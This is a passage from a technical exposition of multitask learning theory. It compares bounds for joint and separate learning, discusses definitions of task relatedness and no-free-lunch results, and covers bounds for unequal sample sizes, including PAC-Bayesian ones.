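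The next step is to choose B. The theorem requires a Lipschitz loss, so Maurer and colleagues replace the zero-one loss with a margin loss, with γ = 1. Even the ideal direction uₜ incurs some of this loss on inputs close to the boundary. B again has to be of order √d for most predictions to reach 1. They show that the ideal predictor of length B has an expected loss of at most ε = √d/(2B). A larger B reduces ε but scales up the complexity terms.

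Writing B as √d/(2ε) and adding ε to the excess risk gives

error on a future task ≤ ε + s/(2ε) + √( 8 ln(4/δ)/T ), with s = √(2π) × [ K√(d/T) + √(K/n) ].

The best ε depends only on K, d, n and T, so the learner can choose it before seeing the data. The first two terms have the product s/2, so their sum is at least 2√(s/2) = √(2s), with equality at ε = √(s/2). The paper gives this minimum as √s, which no ε can achieve, so the figures below use √(2s).

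### A lower bound for separate learning

The other half of the comparison comes from Maurer and Pontil (2008), in *A Uniform Lower Error Bound for Half-Space Learning*. Their result covers algorithms that ignore the coordinate system, in the sense that rotating or reflecting all the inputs rotates or reflects the learned normal vector in the same way. For n < d and any true normal vector u, such an algorithm satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training inputs,

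error ≥ (1/π) × [ √((d − n)/d) − √(ln(1/δ)/d) ].

This is Theorem 7 in the paper by Maurer and colleagues. A symmetry argument explains its main term. The reflection that fixes every vector in the span of the n training inputs and reverses every direction perpendicular to that span leaves the training data unchanged. It must therefore leave the learned vector unchanged too, so the learned vector lies in the span. The span is a random n-dimensional subspace, and the part of u outside it has a length of about √((d − n)/d), which is the sine of the smallest angle the learned vector can make with u. Two half-spaces disagree on a share of the sphere equal to the angle between their normal vectors divided by π. Since an angle is never smaller than its sine, the half-spaces defined by u and the learned vector disagree on a share of at least about √((d − n)/d)/π.

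Maurer and Pontil argue that their bound is better suited to evaluating multitask learning than earlier lower bounds because it holds for every target u. A worst-case bound guarantees only that some target is hard to learn, and the tasks at hand might not include that target.

The class of algorithms includes all kernel methods but not the Lasso, which favours weight vectors with few nonzero coordinates. If each uₜ had only two nonzero coordinates, the Lasso could learn from far fewer examples than the theorem suggests. When the problem has no preferred coordinates, as with a subspace in an arbitrary orientation, there is no reason to use an algorithm that depends on the choice of coordinates.

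### Twelve billion tasks

The comparison works best when n is much larger than K, which makes √(K/n) small, and much smaller than d, which keeps the lower bound high. For example, if K = 2, d = 100,000 and n = 20,000, with δ = 0.0001 for each bound, separate learning has an error of at least 0.282 by Theorem 7. The table gives the upper bound for joint learning.

| Tasks | Joint learning, error on a future task at most |
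|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.80 |
| 100 million | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 0.39 |
| 10 billion | 0.286 |
| 100 billion | 0.245 |
| limit of many tasks | 0.224 |

The upper bound falls below 0.282 at about 12 billion tasks, or 240 trillion training examples. The formula as printed, without the factor of √2, would give about 0.9 billion tasks. The factor has such a large effect because the limit of 0.224 is close to 0.282, so the term that depends on T has to be small.

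Changing the number of examples per task hardly reduces the number of tasks required, which is always at least 11 billion when K = 2 and d = 100,000. With fewer than about 5,700 examples per task, or more than about 73,000, even infinitely many tasks do not guarantee an advantage. Below 5,700, the upper bound for joint learning is too high. Above 73,000, the lower bound for separate learning is too low, and it approaches zero as n approaches d. The theorem then no longer rules out success by separate learning, though it doesn't prove it either.

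For K = 5, the most favourable sample size is about 32,000 examples per task, and the comparison then requires about 3 trillion tasks. The printed formula would give about 10 billion tasks.

Theorem 4 divides its first term by √(nT) instead of √T, so it might need far fewer tasks. But at n = 20,000, its bound approaches √(0.02 × c₂) as the number of tasks grows, which is below 0.282 only if c₂ is less than 4.

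### Simulations with at most 150 tasks

Maurer and colleagues also compared joint and separate learning in simulations, with d = 50 and a true K of 2 or 5. They varied the number of tasks and the number of examples per task from 5 to 150 in steps of 5. For each setting, they drew a random subspace, random normal vectors within it and inputs spread evenly over a sphere. They trained a joint model and separate models with a margin-based loss and limits on the weights. They measured the zero-one error on 1,000 fresh inputs per task and averaged the difference between the methods over ten repetitions.

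Joint learning had lower error than separate learning when there were many tasks with few examples each. A second experiment reused the learned representation on 50 new tasks and gave similar results. The learned subspace was also close to the true one, even for small samples, when there were many tasks.

Three variations tested how robust the advantage was:

- **Noisy labels.** With K = 2, they added a standard normal variable to ⟨uₜ, x⟩ before taking the sign. On their inputs ⟨uₜ, x⟩ itself has a variance of 1, so the noise reverses about a quarter of the labels. The pattern stayed the same, with somewhat smaller differences.
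- **K too high.** When the model used five features and the truth had two, the advantage shrank slightly.
- **K too low.** When the model used two features and the truth had five, performance suffered severely, but joint learning still beat separate learning in the same region.

The paper gives the margin in the training loss as 2/ε, but the derivation above corresponds to a margin of 2ε for inputs of length √d, a difference that matters for anyone who repeats the experiment.

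Next to the results for new tasks, the paper shows a theoretical diagram of the region where the upper bound for joint learning lies below the lower bound for separate learning. The diagram's axes show the same quantities as the plot of the results, but on very different scales. It uses d = 100,000 and extends to 100,000 examples per task and 10¹¹ tasks, nearly 700 million times the number of tasks in the largest simulation. Maurer and colleagues describe the agreement between the diagram and the results as very good apart from the large parameter values.

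In both the simulations and the theory, the advantage of joint learning depends on having many tasks and too few examples to learn each task alone. This agreement supports the theory's account of which quantities matter. These two conditions can help practitioners decide when to try joint training.

Each diagram has its own scale, so their similar shapes are not evidence that the theoretical boundary is in the right place. For K = 2 and 150 tasks of 150 examples, the most data in any simulation, the upper bound exceeds 2.5, so the theory gives no guarantee for the simulated settings. The theoretical diagram marks only where joint learning is proven to be better, so joint learning may also be better outside the marked region. For K = 5, the corrected formula would leave no marked region, since 3 trillion tasks is beyond the edge of the diagram. The simulated tasks share a linear subspace by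 construction, so the results are not evidence that real tasks do.

### Where the billions come from

Maurer and colleagues offer two explanations for the large values. One is that somewhat loose estimates accumulate in the derivation of both bounds. The other is that, for clarity, they chose a noiseless problem of finite dimension, which does not use two strengths of their results, namely that the results do not depend on the input dimension and that they hold in the agnostic setting. Further calculations for K = 2, d = 100,000 and n = 20,000 show how much each factor contributes.

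Two of the loose estimates are easy to improve. The proof bounds the probability density of ⟨u, x⟩ by 0.5√d, but the true maximum is about 0.4√d. Using the true maximum reduces the requirement from 12 billion tasks to about 4 billion. The lower bound replaces an angle with its sine, and using the angle itself raises the unavoidable error of separate learning from 0.282 to 0.346. With both changes, about 1 billion tasks are enough. For K = 5, the requirement falls to about 13 billion, which would put a region of guaranteed advantage back on the diagram.

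A guarantee for the training tasks alone is much cheaper. The trace-norm bound discussed earlier has explicit constants and divides its trace term by √(nT). With the same choice of loss, and apart from a slight dependence on T through a logarithm, it limits the average error to

2 × √( √(K/n) + √( 2Kd(ln(nT) + 1)/(nT) ) ),

which falls below 0.282 at about 5.5 million tasks.

The largest saving comes from using the fact that the data are noise-free. Aliakbarpour and colleagues determine the VC dimension of the joint class of half-spaces on a shared linear representation up to a constant factor. For T ≤ K it is exactly T(d + 1), the same as for T unrelated half-spaces, because any K normal vectors lie in some K-dimensional subspace, so assuming a shared subspace adds no restriction. For T > K it is at most 8(dK + KT + T). The proof writes each prediction as the sign of a polynomial in the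 dK + KT + T parameters and applies Warren's theorem, which limits the number of sign patterns such polynomials can produce.

In the realisable case, a standard VC bound guarantees that every candidate with no training errors has a risk of at most ε once the total number of examples reaches

(8/ε) × [ v ln(16/ε) + ln(2/δ) ],

where v is the VC dimension. Setting ε to 0.282 and the total to 20,000T gives about 11,000 tasks.

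| Guarantee for joint learning | Tasks it covers | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 5 with the correct minimum | future | 12 billion |
| Theorem 5 with both estimates improved | future | 1 billion |
| Trace-norm bound | training | 5.5 million |
| VC bound for a perfect fit | training | 11,000 |

Guaranteeing an advantage on the training tasks therefore takes about a millionth as many tasks as Theorem 5 requires to guarantee one on future tasks. However, the learner must find a representation and predictors that fit every training label. This is a non-convex problem, and the gradient method in the simulations did not always solve it. The VC bound for a perfect fit also does not apply if some labels are wrong, whereas Theorem 5 holds with any amount of noise.

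For future tasks, the results of Cai and colleagues suggest that the true requirement is also far below a billion. They study a similar classification problem, with normally distributed inputs and random labels whose probabilities depend on ⟨βₜ, x⟩, where βₜ is the weight vector of task t. Their estimator averages the products of label and input within each task and then finds the K-dimensional subspace that best fits these T averages. Its error is of order

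√( d/(λ_K nT) ) + √( d/(λ_K² n²T) ),

and for n at least of order K, unless T is exponentially large in n, they prove a lower bound of the same order for every method. Here λ_K measures how strongly the tasks use the least-used direction of the subspace, and equals 1/K if unit weight vectors spread evenly over it. In the example the error is then about 3.2/√T, or 0.1 at a thousand tasks, before an unspecified constant. Unlike Theorem 5, this result requires the training tasks to use every direction of the subspace. If one direction appears in only one task in a thousand, λ_K is at most 0.001, and the first term is at least 22 times larger.

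## Checking what a bound assumes about how tasks are related

Outside simulations, practitioners rarely know whether their tasks are related. The bounds on the gap between risk and training error hold whether or not they are. Baxter also uses covering numbers to prove a bound for a fixed set of tasks, and it holds for any T distributions because the covering numbers take the worst case over all distributions. The bounds derived earlier with Rademacher and Gaussian averages also don't require the tasks to be related.

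### Where relatedness enters

The risk of the learned predictors has two parts:

task-averaged risk = lowest risk that H and F allow + excess risk.

Theorists call the lowest risk the approximation error, and even a learner that knew all T distributions could not get below it. This error depends on how the tasks are related, because one representation has to serve them all. The bounds limit only the excess risk above it. Maurer and colleagues describe a small approximation error as a hope underlying their approach. They avoid the word "assumption" because their theorem holds however large this error is.

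Much therefore depends on the choice of H. Baxter calls H the learner's hyper-bias and argues that it is often far easier to choose than the features themselves, because one only has to specify a broad class that contains good features, such as a class of neural networks.

### Two tasks that need different features

Suppose an input consists of two signs, x₁ and x₂, and all four combinations are equally likely. The label is x₁ in task 1 and x₂ in task 2. The representation computes a single feature with two possible values, so K = 1, and H contains all 16 such features. A task-specific predictor maps the feature's value to a label in one of four ways.

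To get both tasks right, the predictors must give each of the four inputs a different pair of labels, but a feature with two values can produce only two pairs. At least two inputs therefore get a wrong label, so at least two of the eight predictions are wrong and the lowest possible task-averaged risk is 0.25. The feature x₁ achieves this risk, with no errors on task 1 and chance performance on task 2. A feature that is +1 only when both signs are positive also achieves it, with an error rate of 0.25 on each task.

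The learner chooses among 16 × 4² = 256 lists. With 1,000 examples per task and δ = 0.05, the finite-class bound limits the average gap between training error and risk to 0.046. Since the risk is at least 0.25, the training error must be at least 0.20. With 100,000 examples per task, the gap is at most 0.005 and the training error is at least 0.245. More data narrows this gap but does not lower the risk.

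Separate learning, which picks one of the 16 classifiers for each task, also has 16² = 256 lists to choose from and the same bound on the gap. But it fits both training samples perfectly, so its average risk is at most 0.046. The difference between the methods comes entirely from the training error. Baxter proves that the number of examples per task that his bound for a fixed set of tasks requires never rises as tasks are added, but here adding task 2 to task 1 raises the lowest average risk from 0 to 0.25.

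Whether the tasks count as related depends on H and F, as in Maurer's operational definition of relatedness. The feature 2x₁ + x₂ has a different value for each input. If the predictors were cut-offs on this feature, they could solve task 1 perfectly and task 2 with an error rate of 0.25, an average error rate of 0.125. If they could assign any label to each of the four values, they could solve both tasks perfectly.

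A practical check is to compare the joint training error with the training errors of separate models of the same kind. Separate models can always fit at least as well, and with few examples they may fit better only because they fit noise. A large difference that persists as the number of examples grows is evidence that the shared representation does not suit the tasks.

### What an average conceals

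If 49 predictors are perfect and one is wrong every time, the average error over 50 tasks is 0.02. An average risk of ε over T tasks guarantees only that the risk on each task is at most Tε. For this bound to guarantee an error rate of at most 0.1 on each of 50 tasks, the average would have to be at most 0.002. By Markov's inequality, an average of 0.02 still means that at most two of the 50 tasks have an error rate of 0.5 or more.

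A bound for each task can come from a union bound over all representations, all predictors and all tasks. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every task at once,

gap ≤ √( [ln|H| + ln|F| + ln(T/δ)] / (2n) ).

Here T no longer divides ln|H|. In the earlier example with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ representations, 2¹⁰ predictors and 100 tasks of 500 examples, this bound is 0.84, compared with 0.12 for the bound on the average. It is larger because it must hold even when a representation happens to fit the noise in one particular task.

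The learner can avoid this problem by choosing h from half of each task's examples and fitting the task-specific predictors on the other half. Because h does not depend on the second half, ln|H| drops out of the bound, and the gap is at most 0.17 on every task. However, this bounds only the gap. If h suits 99 tasks but not the hundredth, the hundredth will have a high training error on the second half.

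A theorem can guarantee a low error on every task in advance only if it assumes a connection between the lowest error on one task and the errors on the others. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) point out in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* that the usual results on average risk cannot replace this assumption, because any bound on the worst task that follows from them improves only with n, the size of a single dataset.

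### Tasks that are transformations of one another

*Exploiting Task Relatedness for Mulitple Task Learning* (Ben-David and Schuller, 2003) and *A Notion of Task Relatedness Yielding Provable Multiple-Task Learning Guarantees* (Ben-David and Borbely, 2008) assume that each task's distribution is a transformed version of every other task's. The learner knows the set of possible transformations, but not which one connects two given tasks.

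Suppose 100 cameras record the same kind of scene, each mounted at one of 1,024 equally spaced angles. A classifier's risk on one camera is the same as the risk of a suitably rotated version on any other. The lowest risk that rotated versions of a classifier can reach is therefore equal for all cameras, so a bound on the average of these lowest risks is also a bound for each task.

A version of the finite-class argument shows the size of the benefit. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ classifiers to choose from, not counting rotations, and 1,000 examples per camera. The learner uses half of the examples to choose one classifier for all cameras, along with provisional rotations, and the other half to choose the final rotation for each camera. With probability at least 0.95, the risk on every camera is then at most 0.34 above the average training error of the joint stage. For separate learning with all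 1,000 examples, the corresponding bound is 0.60 above the training error.

Part of the 0.34 does not shrink as the number of cameras grows, because each camera's rotation has to be estimated from its own data. Hanneke and Kpotufe note that the bound of Ben-David and Borbely likewise keeps a term of order 1/√n, though it has no term for the difference between the distributions. *Learning Multiple Tasks with Kernel Methods* describes the bounds of Ben-David and Schuller as tighter than Baxter's and valid for each task. Both papers on transformations also give conditions under which joint learning needs smaller samples than separate learning.

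The two tasks with labels x₁ and x₂ are closely related in this sense, because swapping x₁ and x₂ turns one task into the other. A learner that knew about the swap could use a single rule, "the label is one of the signs", and choose which sign to use for each task, but a learner limited to one shared feature with two values gets a quarter of the labels wrong.

### Predictors close to a common centre

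Another definition, for linear predictors, is that the weight vector of task t is vₜ = v₀ + uₜ, where the shared centre v₀ has length at most B and the deviation uₜ has length at most r. The learner does not know the centre. Regularised multitask support vector machines use this idea by penalising the distance of each task's weights from common ones.

The random walks from the linear proofs give the bound in two steps. The centre is the same for all tasks, so its largest signed sum is B times the length of one long walk with nT steps. The deviations are separate, so each has its own walk of n steps. For inputs of length at most 1, dividing by nT gives

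R̂ ≤ B/√(nT) + r/√n.

With 1,000 tasks of 100 examples each and r = 0.2B, this bound is 0.023B, compared with 0.12B for learning each task separately with weight vectors of length up to 1.2B. Neither the input dimension nor the covariance of the inputs matters.

Closeness to a common centre is a different kind of relatedness from a shared subspace. If the weight vectors have length B and point evenly in all directions of a five-dimensional subspace, their average is close to zero. Their deviations from it then have length about B, so the bound based on those deviations shows no benefit from learning the tasks together, although the trace-norm bound may. Conversely, weight vectors can all lie near one centre and still differ from it in a thousand directions. If the learner sets r too small for its tasks, the bound on the generalisation gap remains valid, but the approximation error rises.

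### Transfer exponents

Hanneke and Kpotufe relate tasks through the errors of whole classifiers. They single out one task as the target and call the others sources. A source has transfer exponent ρ to the target if, for some constant C and every classifier in the class,

excess risk on the target ≤ C × (excess risk on the source)^(1/ρ).

When ρ = 1, a classifier that does well on the source does about equally well on the target. When ρ = 2, an excess risk of 0.0001 on the source guarantees no better than 0.01 on the target, up to a constant factor. Task diversity is a similar comparison between source and target, but for representations.

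Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the target inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct cut-off is 0.5 in both. A cut-off at 0.6 has an error rate of 0.05 on the source and 0.10 on the target. For every cut-off, the target error is at most twice the source error, so ρ = 1 and C = 2. Many older bounds instead add the largest difference between a classifier's source error and its target error. This difference is 0.25 here, so those bounds stay above 0.25 however much source data there is, while the actual error goes to zero.

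The transfer exponent ρ can also depend on the direction of transfer. If the source has few inputs near the correct cut-off, a learner can misplace the cut-off slightly without making many mistakes on the source. For example, when the density of source inputs rises linearly from zero at the cut-off and the target inputs are evenly spread, ρ is 2 from source to target and 1 from target to source. Symmetric measures of distance between distributions do not capture this difference.

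With a single source and exponent ρ, n source examples are worth about n^(1/ρ) target examples, so 10,000 source examples are worth about 100 target examples when ρ = 2. The exponent can also be below 1, in which case a source example is worth more than a target example.

### Useful tasks that the data cannot identify

If we know a source's transfer exponent, we can say how much the source should help. Hanneke and Kpotufe ask whether a learner can get this help without knowing the exponents. They consider T source tasks with n examples each and a target with m examples, where m may be zero. The classifiers come from a class of finite VC dimension, and one classifier in the class is the best for every task. In terms of approximation error, these tasks are about as closely related as tasks can be, because using one classifier for all of them adds no error.

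The answer depends on the noise in the labels, which is described by a Bernstein condition. For some β between 0 and 1, the probability that a classifier disagrees with the best one is at most a constant times its excess risk to the power β. The condition imposes no restriction at β = 0, and the noise is low at β = 1. With n examples of a single task, the best rate for the excess risk is n^(−1/(2−β)), which improves from 1/√n to 1/n as β goes from 0 to 1.

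A learner that knows the exponents can rank the tasks from the smallest ρ to the largest, with the target itself counted at ρ = 1. When all exponents are at least 1, the best possible expected excess risk on the target is, up to constants and logarithms, the smallest value over t of

(number of examples in the t closest tasks)^( −1/((2−β)ρ̄ₜ) ),

where ρ̄ₜ is the average exponent of those t tasks, weighted by sample size. For β = 0.5 and 1,000 sources with ρ = 1 and two examples each, this is about 0.006. Two target examples alone would give 0.63.

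A learner that knows the ranking can achieve this rate without knowing the exponents or β. For every t, it pools the t closest datasets and keeps the classifiers whose training error on the pool is not clearly worse than the lowest. It then returns a classifier that it kept for every t.

Without the ranking, the benefit can disappear entirely. The no-free-lunch theorem covers any β below 1 and any n < 2/β − 1. If T is large enough, then for every learner that relies on the data alone there is a problem of this kind on which its expected excess risk on the target is at least

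c × min(1, m^(−1/(2−β))),

where c is a universal constant. This is the rate for the target data alone, and with no target data it is a constant. On the same problems, a learner with the ranking can get below any positive error, given enough tasks.

The proof needs only two inputs, x₀ and x₁. The label of x₀ is known, and the learner has to find the best label for x₁. There are two kinds of source:

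- A benign source always produces x₁ with the correct label, so one benign dataset would settle the question.
- A noisy source rarely produces x₁, and the label is then correct only slightly more than half the time.

Sometimes a noisy source produces x₁ in all n examples, with the same label each time. Such a dataset looks just like a benign one, but its label is wrong almost half the time. With M noisy sources, the probability that a noisy source produces x₁ in a given example is proportional to (nM)^(−β/(2−β)). For fixed n, the expected number of these misleading datasets therefore grows like M to the power (2 − (n+1)β)/(2−β). By chance, one label outnumbers the other among them by about the square root of their number. Once this imbalance exceeds the number A of benign datasets, counting labels no longer identifies the correct one. The exponent is positive only if n < 2/β − 1, which explains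 the condition on n.

The full theorem requires M to be at least 3A, and M raised to the same power to be at least a constant times A² × 2^(15n). For β = 0.5, n = 2 and 16 benign sources, that means about 2 × 10³⁴ noisy sources, ignoring the constant. The theorem therefore gives no evidence that a few hundred tasks would cause this failure, though it does not show that smaller collections are safe. Its constants are also small, and the central step of the proof shows only that the learner picks the wrong label with a probability of at least about one in 97,000.

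A learner doesn't always need the ranking. At β = 1, pooling all the data and minimising the training error is nearly optimal. Pooling also works if a fixed fraction of the examples comes from tasks with small exponents. In other cases pooling can do harm, even with a single source. Hanneke and Kpotufe construct a source and a target with the same best classifier for which pooling has an expected excess risk of at least 0.25 on the target. At β = 0, 100 target examples and 80,000 source examples satisfy their condition on the sample sizes, and the target examples alone would give an error of order 0.1.

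### More examples per task

At β = 0.5, the condition n < 2/β − 1 allows at most two examples per task, which leaves open whether larger samples would let the learner recognise the useful tasks. Hanneke and Xu (2026) prove in *When More Data Doesn't Help* that larger samples do not always help.

The argument starts with a simple case where β = 0. One task's labels are slightly biased towards the correct answer, and every other task's labels are fair coin tosses. The bias is √(ln(1/δ)/n), so a learner that knows which task's data to use is wrong with probability at most δ. But with enough coin-toss tasks, some will look just as biased by chance, in either direction. With about δ⁻⁸ tasks, or 100 million for δ = 0.1, any learner that relies on the data alone is wrong with probability at least 0.14, whatever n is. This does not yet prove that the learner misses the best rate, because the best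 worst-case rate for these exponents is of the same order as the bias.

The main theorem covers β between 0 and 1 and any n. It again uses two inputs, but now both kinds of source are noisy. The target has the same distribution as the less noisy sources, called fair, and there are no target data. A wrong label for x₁ costs (n√T)^(−1/(2−β)) on a fair task and (nT)^(−1/(2−β)) on a noisy one. The theorem has two conditions:

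T ≥ n^( nβ/(1−β) ) and number of fair sources = √( T × n^(nβ/(2−β)) ).

Any learner that uses only the data then has an expected excess risk on the target of at least order (n√T)^(−1/(2−β)). A learner that is also given which sources are fair can pool them and reduce this risk by a factor of order exp(−n^(nβ/(2(2−β)))).

The table compares the reach of the two theorems.

| β | Largest n in the 2020 theorem | Tasks needed in the 2026 theorem for n = 20 |
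|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 690 million |
| 0.25 | 6 | 470 million |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10²⁶ |
| 0.75 | 1 | 10⁷⁸ |

For β = 0.1, the printed condition would require only about 780 tasks, but with that many tasks the construction would assign x₁ a probability above 1. The number of tasks must reach about 690 million before that probability falls to 1.

For β = 0.5 and n = 10, the theorem applies when there are at least 10 billion tasks, about 4.6 million of them fair at that minimum. By a normal approximation, pooling only the fair datasets then gives the wrong label less than once in a million attempts, while pooling all the data gives it about 8 per cent of the time. For n = 4, the minimum is 256 tasks, 40 of them fair, and both methods are wrong about one time in eight. The two methods can therefore have similar error rates even when the theorem's conditions are met.

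The 2026 theorem also describes a milder failure than the 2020 theorem. Its lower bound still falls as T grows, and Hanneke and Xu show that pooling matches it up to a logarithmic factor. In the example with 10 billion tasks, a wrong label adds only 0.0001 to the excess risk on the target, whereas learning from ten examples of one task would give an excess risk of order 0.2. Joint learning is still far better than separate learning here, but its rate is slower than a learner with more information could reach.

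If the number of tasks T grows no faster than a power of ln n, pooling is nearly optimal. All known impossibility results for β above 0 require T to be at least exponential in n. Hanneke and Xu leave open what happens between these two rates.

### Why the average bounds still hold

Both no-free-lunch theorems are consistent with the results of Baxter and Maurer, because those results bound an average over tasks, while the theorems concern one chosen target. The 2020 construction has 16 benign and 2 × 10³⁴ noisy source tasks. A learner that picks the wrong label for x₁ is wrong every time on the benign tasks, but they are a negligible share of the total. On the noisy tasks, the mistake adds almost no excess risk, because x₁ is rare and its labels are nearly random. The average excess risk is therefore practically zero, as the average bound requires, while the excess risk on the target can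 be as high as 0.25.

The same holds for the 2026 construction. In the example with 10 billion tasks, a wrong label adds 0.0001 to the error on the fair tasks and about 0.00000005 on the others. The average increase is about 0.0000001. The finite-class bound for choosing one of two shared classifiers allows a gap of 0.000004, so the wrong classifier is well within the bound.

Baxter's guarantee for tasks outside the training set assumes that they come from the same environment as the training tasks. In the no-free-lunch constructions, the target is not drawn at random. If it were drawn at random from the 10 billion sources, the probability of getting a noisy task would be more than 0.999, so choosing the wrong label would hardly matter.

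## Handling unequal sample sizes and dependent data

The theorems of Baxter and Maurer assume that each of the T tasks has the same number of examples, n, and that all nT examples are independent. Real datasets often satisfy neither condition. If each user of a photo service is a task, one user may have labelled ten pictures and another a thousand, and a single group picture can serve as an example for everyone in it. Replacing n with the average sample size does not give a correct bound when the sizes are unequal.

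### The harmonic mean of the sample sizes

Let task t have nₜ examples, and let N be the total over all tasks. For a fixed list of predictors, the average training error is

(1/T) × Σₜ (1/nₜ) × Σᵢ (loss on example i of task t).

Each loss lies between 0 and 1, so a single example of task t can change this average by at most 1/(Tnₜ). An example from a small task therefore has more influence than one from a large task. The general form of Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a deviation of ε or more to exp(−2ε²/S), where S is the sum of the squares of these maximum changes. Task t contributes nₜ × 1/(Tnₜ)² = 1/(T²nₜ) to the sum, which gives

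S = (1/T²) × (1/n₁ + … + 1/n_T) = 1/(T n_h), where n_h = T / (1/n₁ + … + 1/n_T).

The number n_h is the harmonic mean of the sample sizes. The union bound over all lists works as before, and for finite classes the result is

average gap ≤ √( [ ln|F| + (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / T ] / (2n_h) ).

Suppose that nine tasks have 1,000 examples each and a tenth has 10. The reciprocals of the sample sizes add up to 0.109, so the harmonic mean n_h is about 92, compared with an ordinary mean of 901 and a minimum of 10. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ representations, 2¹⁰ task-specific predictors and δ = 0.05, the average gap is at most 0.65. Using the ordinary mean instead of n_h would wrongly give a bound of 0.21.

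The small task has about 0.1 per cent of the examples but accounts for 92 per cent of the sum of reciprocal sample sizes. Adding ten examples to it would raise n_h to 169, whereas unlimited data for the other nine tasks would raise n_h only to 100.

Bounding the small task's gap separately improves on the figure of 0.65. For the nine large tasks alone, the finite-class bound limits the average gap to 0.205. The gap on the tenth task cannot exceed 1, so the average over all ten is at most 0.9 × 0.205 + 0.1 = 0.28. Hoeffding's inequality does not use the fact that the small task's gap is at most 1.

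Replacing n with n_h can also be too pessimistic in Rademacher bounds. The confidence term depends on n_h because McDiarmid's inequality sums the same squares. But the Rademacher average for separate linear predictors is at most the mean of B/√nₜ over tasks, which is 0.060B in the example, while B/√n_h is 0.104B.

### Weighting tasks or examples equally

The task-averaged risk gives each task a weight of 1/T. Another natural choice is to give task t a weight of nₜ/N, so that every example counts equally. Zakerinia and Lampert (2025), in *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes*, call the first risk task-centric and the second sample-centric. The two are equal when all tasks have the same number of examples.

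If the tasks are customers and each should get good service, the task-centric risk is the better measure. The sample-centric risk is better if the aim is to minimise total mistakes and tasks with more training data will also produce more of the future cases. Zakerinia and Lampert illustrate this second case with products as tasks and individual sales as examples.

In the example with ten tasks, suppose the error rate is 0.05 on each large task and 0.5 on the small one. The task-centric risk is 0.095, but the sample-centric risk is only 0.0505 because the small task hardly affects it. Training on the summed loss over all examples minimises the sample-centric training error, which may not be what users intend.

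The sample-centric risk is easier to bound because every loss has the same weight, 1/N. Hoeffding's inequality then gives exp(−2Nε²), and the ordinary mean of the sample sizes replaces n in the finite-class bound. The value of 0.21, which was wrong for the task-centric gap, is therefore correct for the sample-centric gap.

### PAC-Bayesian bounds with a learned prior

Zakerinia and Lampert use PAC-Bayesian bounds, which combine "probably approximately correct" guarantees with prior distributions. The learner produces a probability distribution Q over predictors, called the posterior, and draws a predictor from Q for each prediction. The risk and training error of Q are averages over these draws.

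The bound compares Q with a prior P, a distribution over predictors chosen before seeing the data. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), the mean of ln(Q(f)/P(f)) when f comes from Q. It is zero if Q equals P, and large if Q favours predictors that P considers unlikely. In the form that Zakerinia and Lampert quote from McAllester's work of 1998, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every Q at once,

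risk of Q ≤ training error of Q + √( [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + 2.5 ln n + 8] / (2n − 1) ).

If P spreads its weight equally over N₀ predictors and Q puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence is ln N₀, the same complexity term as in the finite-class bound. If P is unequal, the divergence is smaller for predictors to which P gives more weight. For example, if P and Q are normal distributions over weight vectors with centres w₀ and w and the same variance s² in every direction, the divergence is ‖w − w₀‖²/(2s²). A prior centred near good weights therefore gives a much smaller bound, but with only one task the learner cannot use the training data to find that centre.

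With several tasks, the learner can choose a shared prior from the data at an additional cost. It starts from a hyper-prior, which is a fixed distribution over priors. After seeing the data, it chooses a hyper-posterior, also a distribution over priors, and a posterior Qₜ for each task. The total divergence is

C = KL(hyper-posterior‖hyper-prior) + Σₜ (mean of KL(Qₜ‖P)),

where the mean is over priors P drawn from the hyper-posterior. The standard multitask bound, Theorem 2.1 of Zakerinia and Lampert, holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

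task-centric risk ≤ task-centric training error + √( [C + ln(4Tn_h/δ) + 1] / (2Tn_h) ).

The first part of C accounts for the shared prior and is counted only once, so its contribution per task shrinks as T grows. The second part accounts for the task-specific posteriors. For finite classes, each representation can define a uniform prior over the |F| predictors built on it. If the learner then selects one representation and one predictor per task, C is ln|H| + T ln|F|, which is again the logarithm of the number of lists.

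The proof uses a change-of-measure inequality, which bounds the mean of any function under the learned distribution by the divergence plus the logarithm of the mean of the function's exponential under the prior. Because the prior does not depend on the data, the proof can average over the data first, one task at a time. With a parameter λ, task t contributes a factor of at most exp(λ²/(8T²nₜ)). These bounds multiply to exp(λ²/(8Tn_h)), so the harmonic mean appears for the same reason as before.

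### Why the balanced proof of a fast rate fails

This bound shrinks like a square root even when the training error is zero. PAC-Bayesian theory has a faster alternative for small errors, as local Rademacher averages do for uniform convergence. It measures the difference between training error q and risk p with

kl(q|p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

the divergence between two coin tosses with these probabilities. For a single task,

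kl(training error|risk) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n.

Zakerinia and Lampert print 2n in the denominator, but the lemma they cite for it has n. The bound on the risk is the largest p that satisfies the inequality. If the right-hand side is 0.02, the risk is at most 0.396 when the training error is 0.30, and at most 0.020 when the training error is zero. Pinsker's inequality, kl(q|p) ≥ 2(q − p)², turns the same result into a square-root bound, which gives 0.400 and 0.100 for the same two training errors.

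Earlier work extended this result to many tasks with equal sample sizes. The proof needs a finite upper limit, valid for every error rate, on the mean of exp(Tλ × kl(average training error|risk)). A larger λ gives a better bound, and λ can be as large as n when every task has n samples. Lemma 3.1 of Zakerinia and Lampert shows that when sample sizes are unequal, no finite upper limit exists if λ exceeds the smallest sample size, n_min.

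A very unlikely outcome causes this. Suppose every task has the same tiny error rate μ, and the predictor for the smallest task gets all n_min training examples wrong while the other tasks have no errors. The probability of this is about μ^(n_min). The average training error is then 1/T, and the exponential is a constant times μ^(−λ), so the outcome contributes about μ^(n_min − λ) to the mean. If λ > n_min, this contribution grows without limit as μ approaches zero. If every task had n examples, an average training error of 1/T would require n mistakes, and the problem would not arise at λ = n.

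In the example with nine large tasks and one small one, the proof requires λ to be at most 10, although the harmonic mean of the sample sizes is 92. The resulting bound would behave as if every task had only ten examples, no matter how much data the other nine had. It could be worse than the square-root bound.

### A joint constraint on the risks

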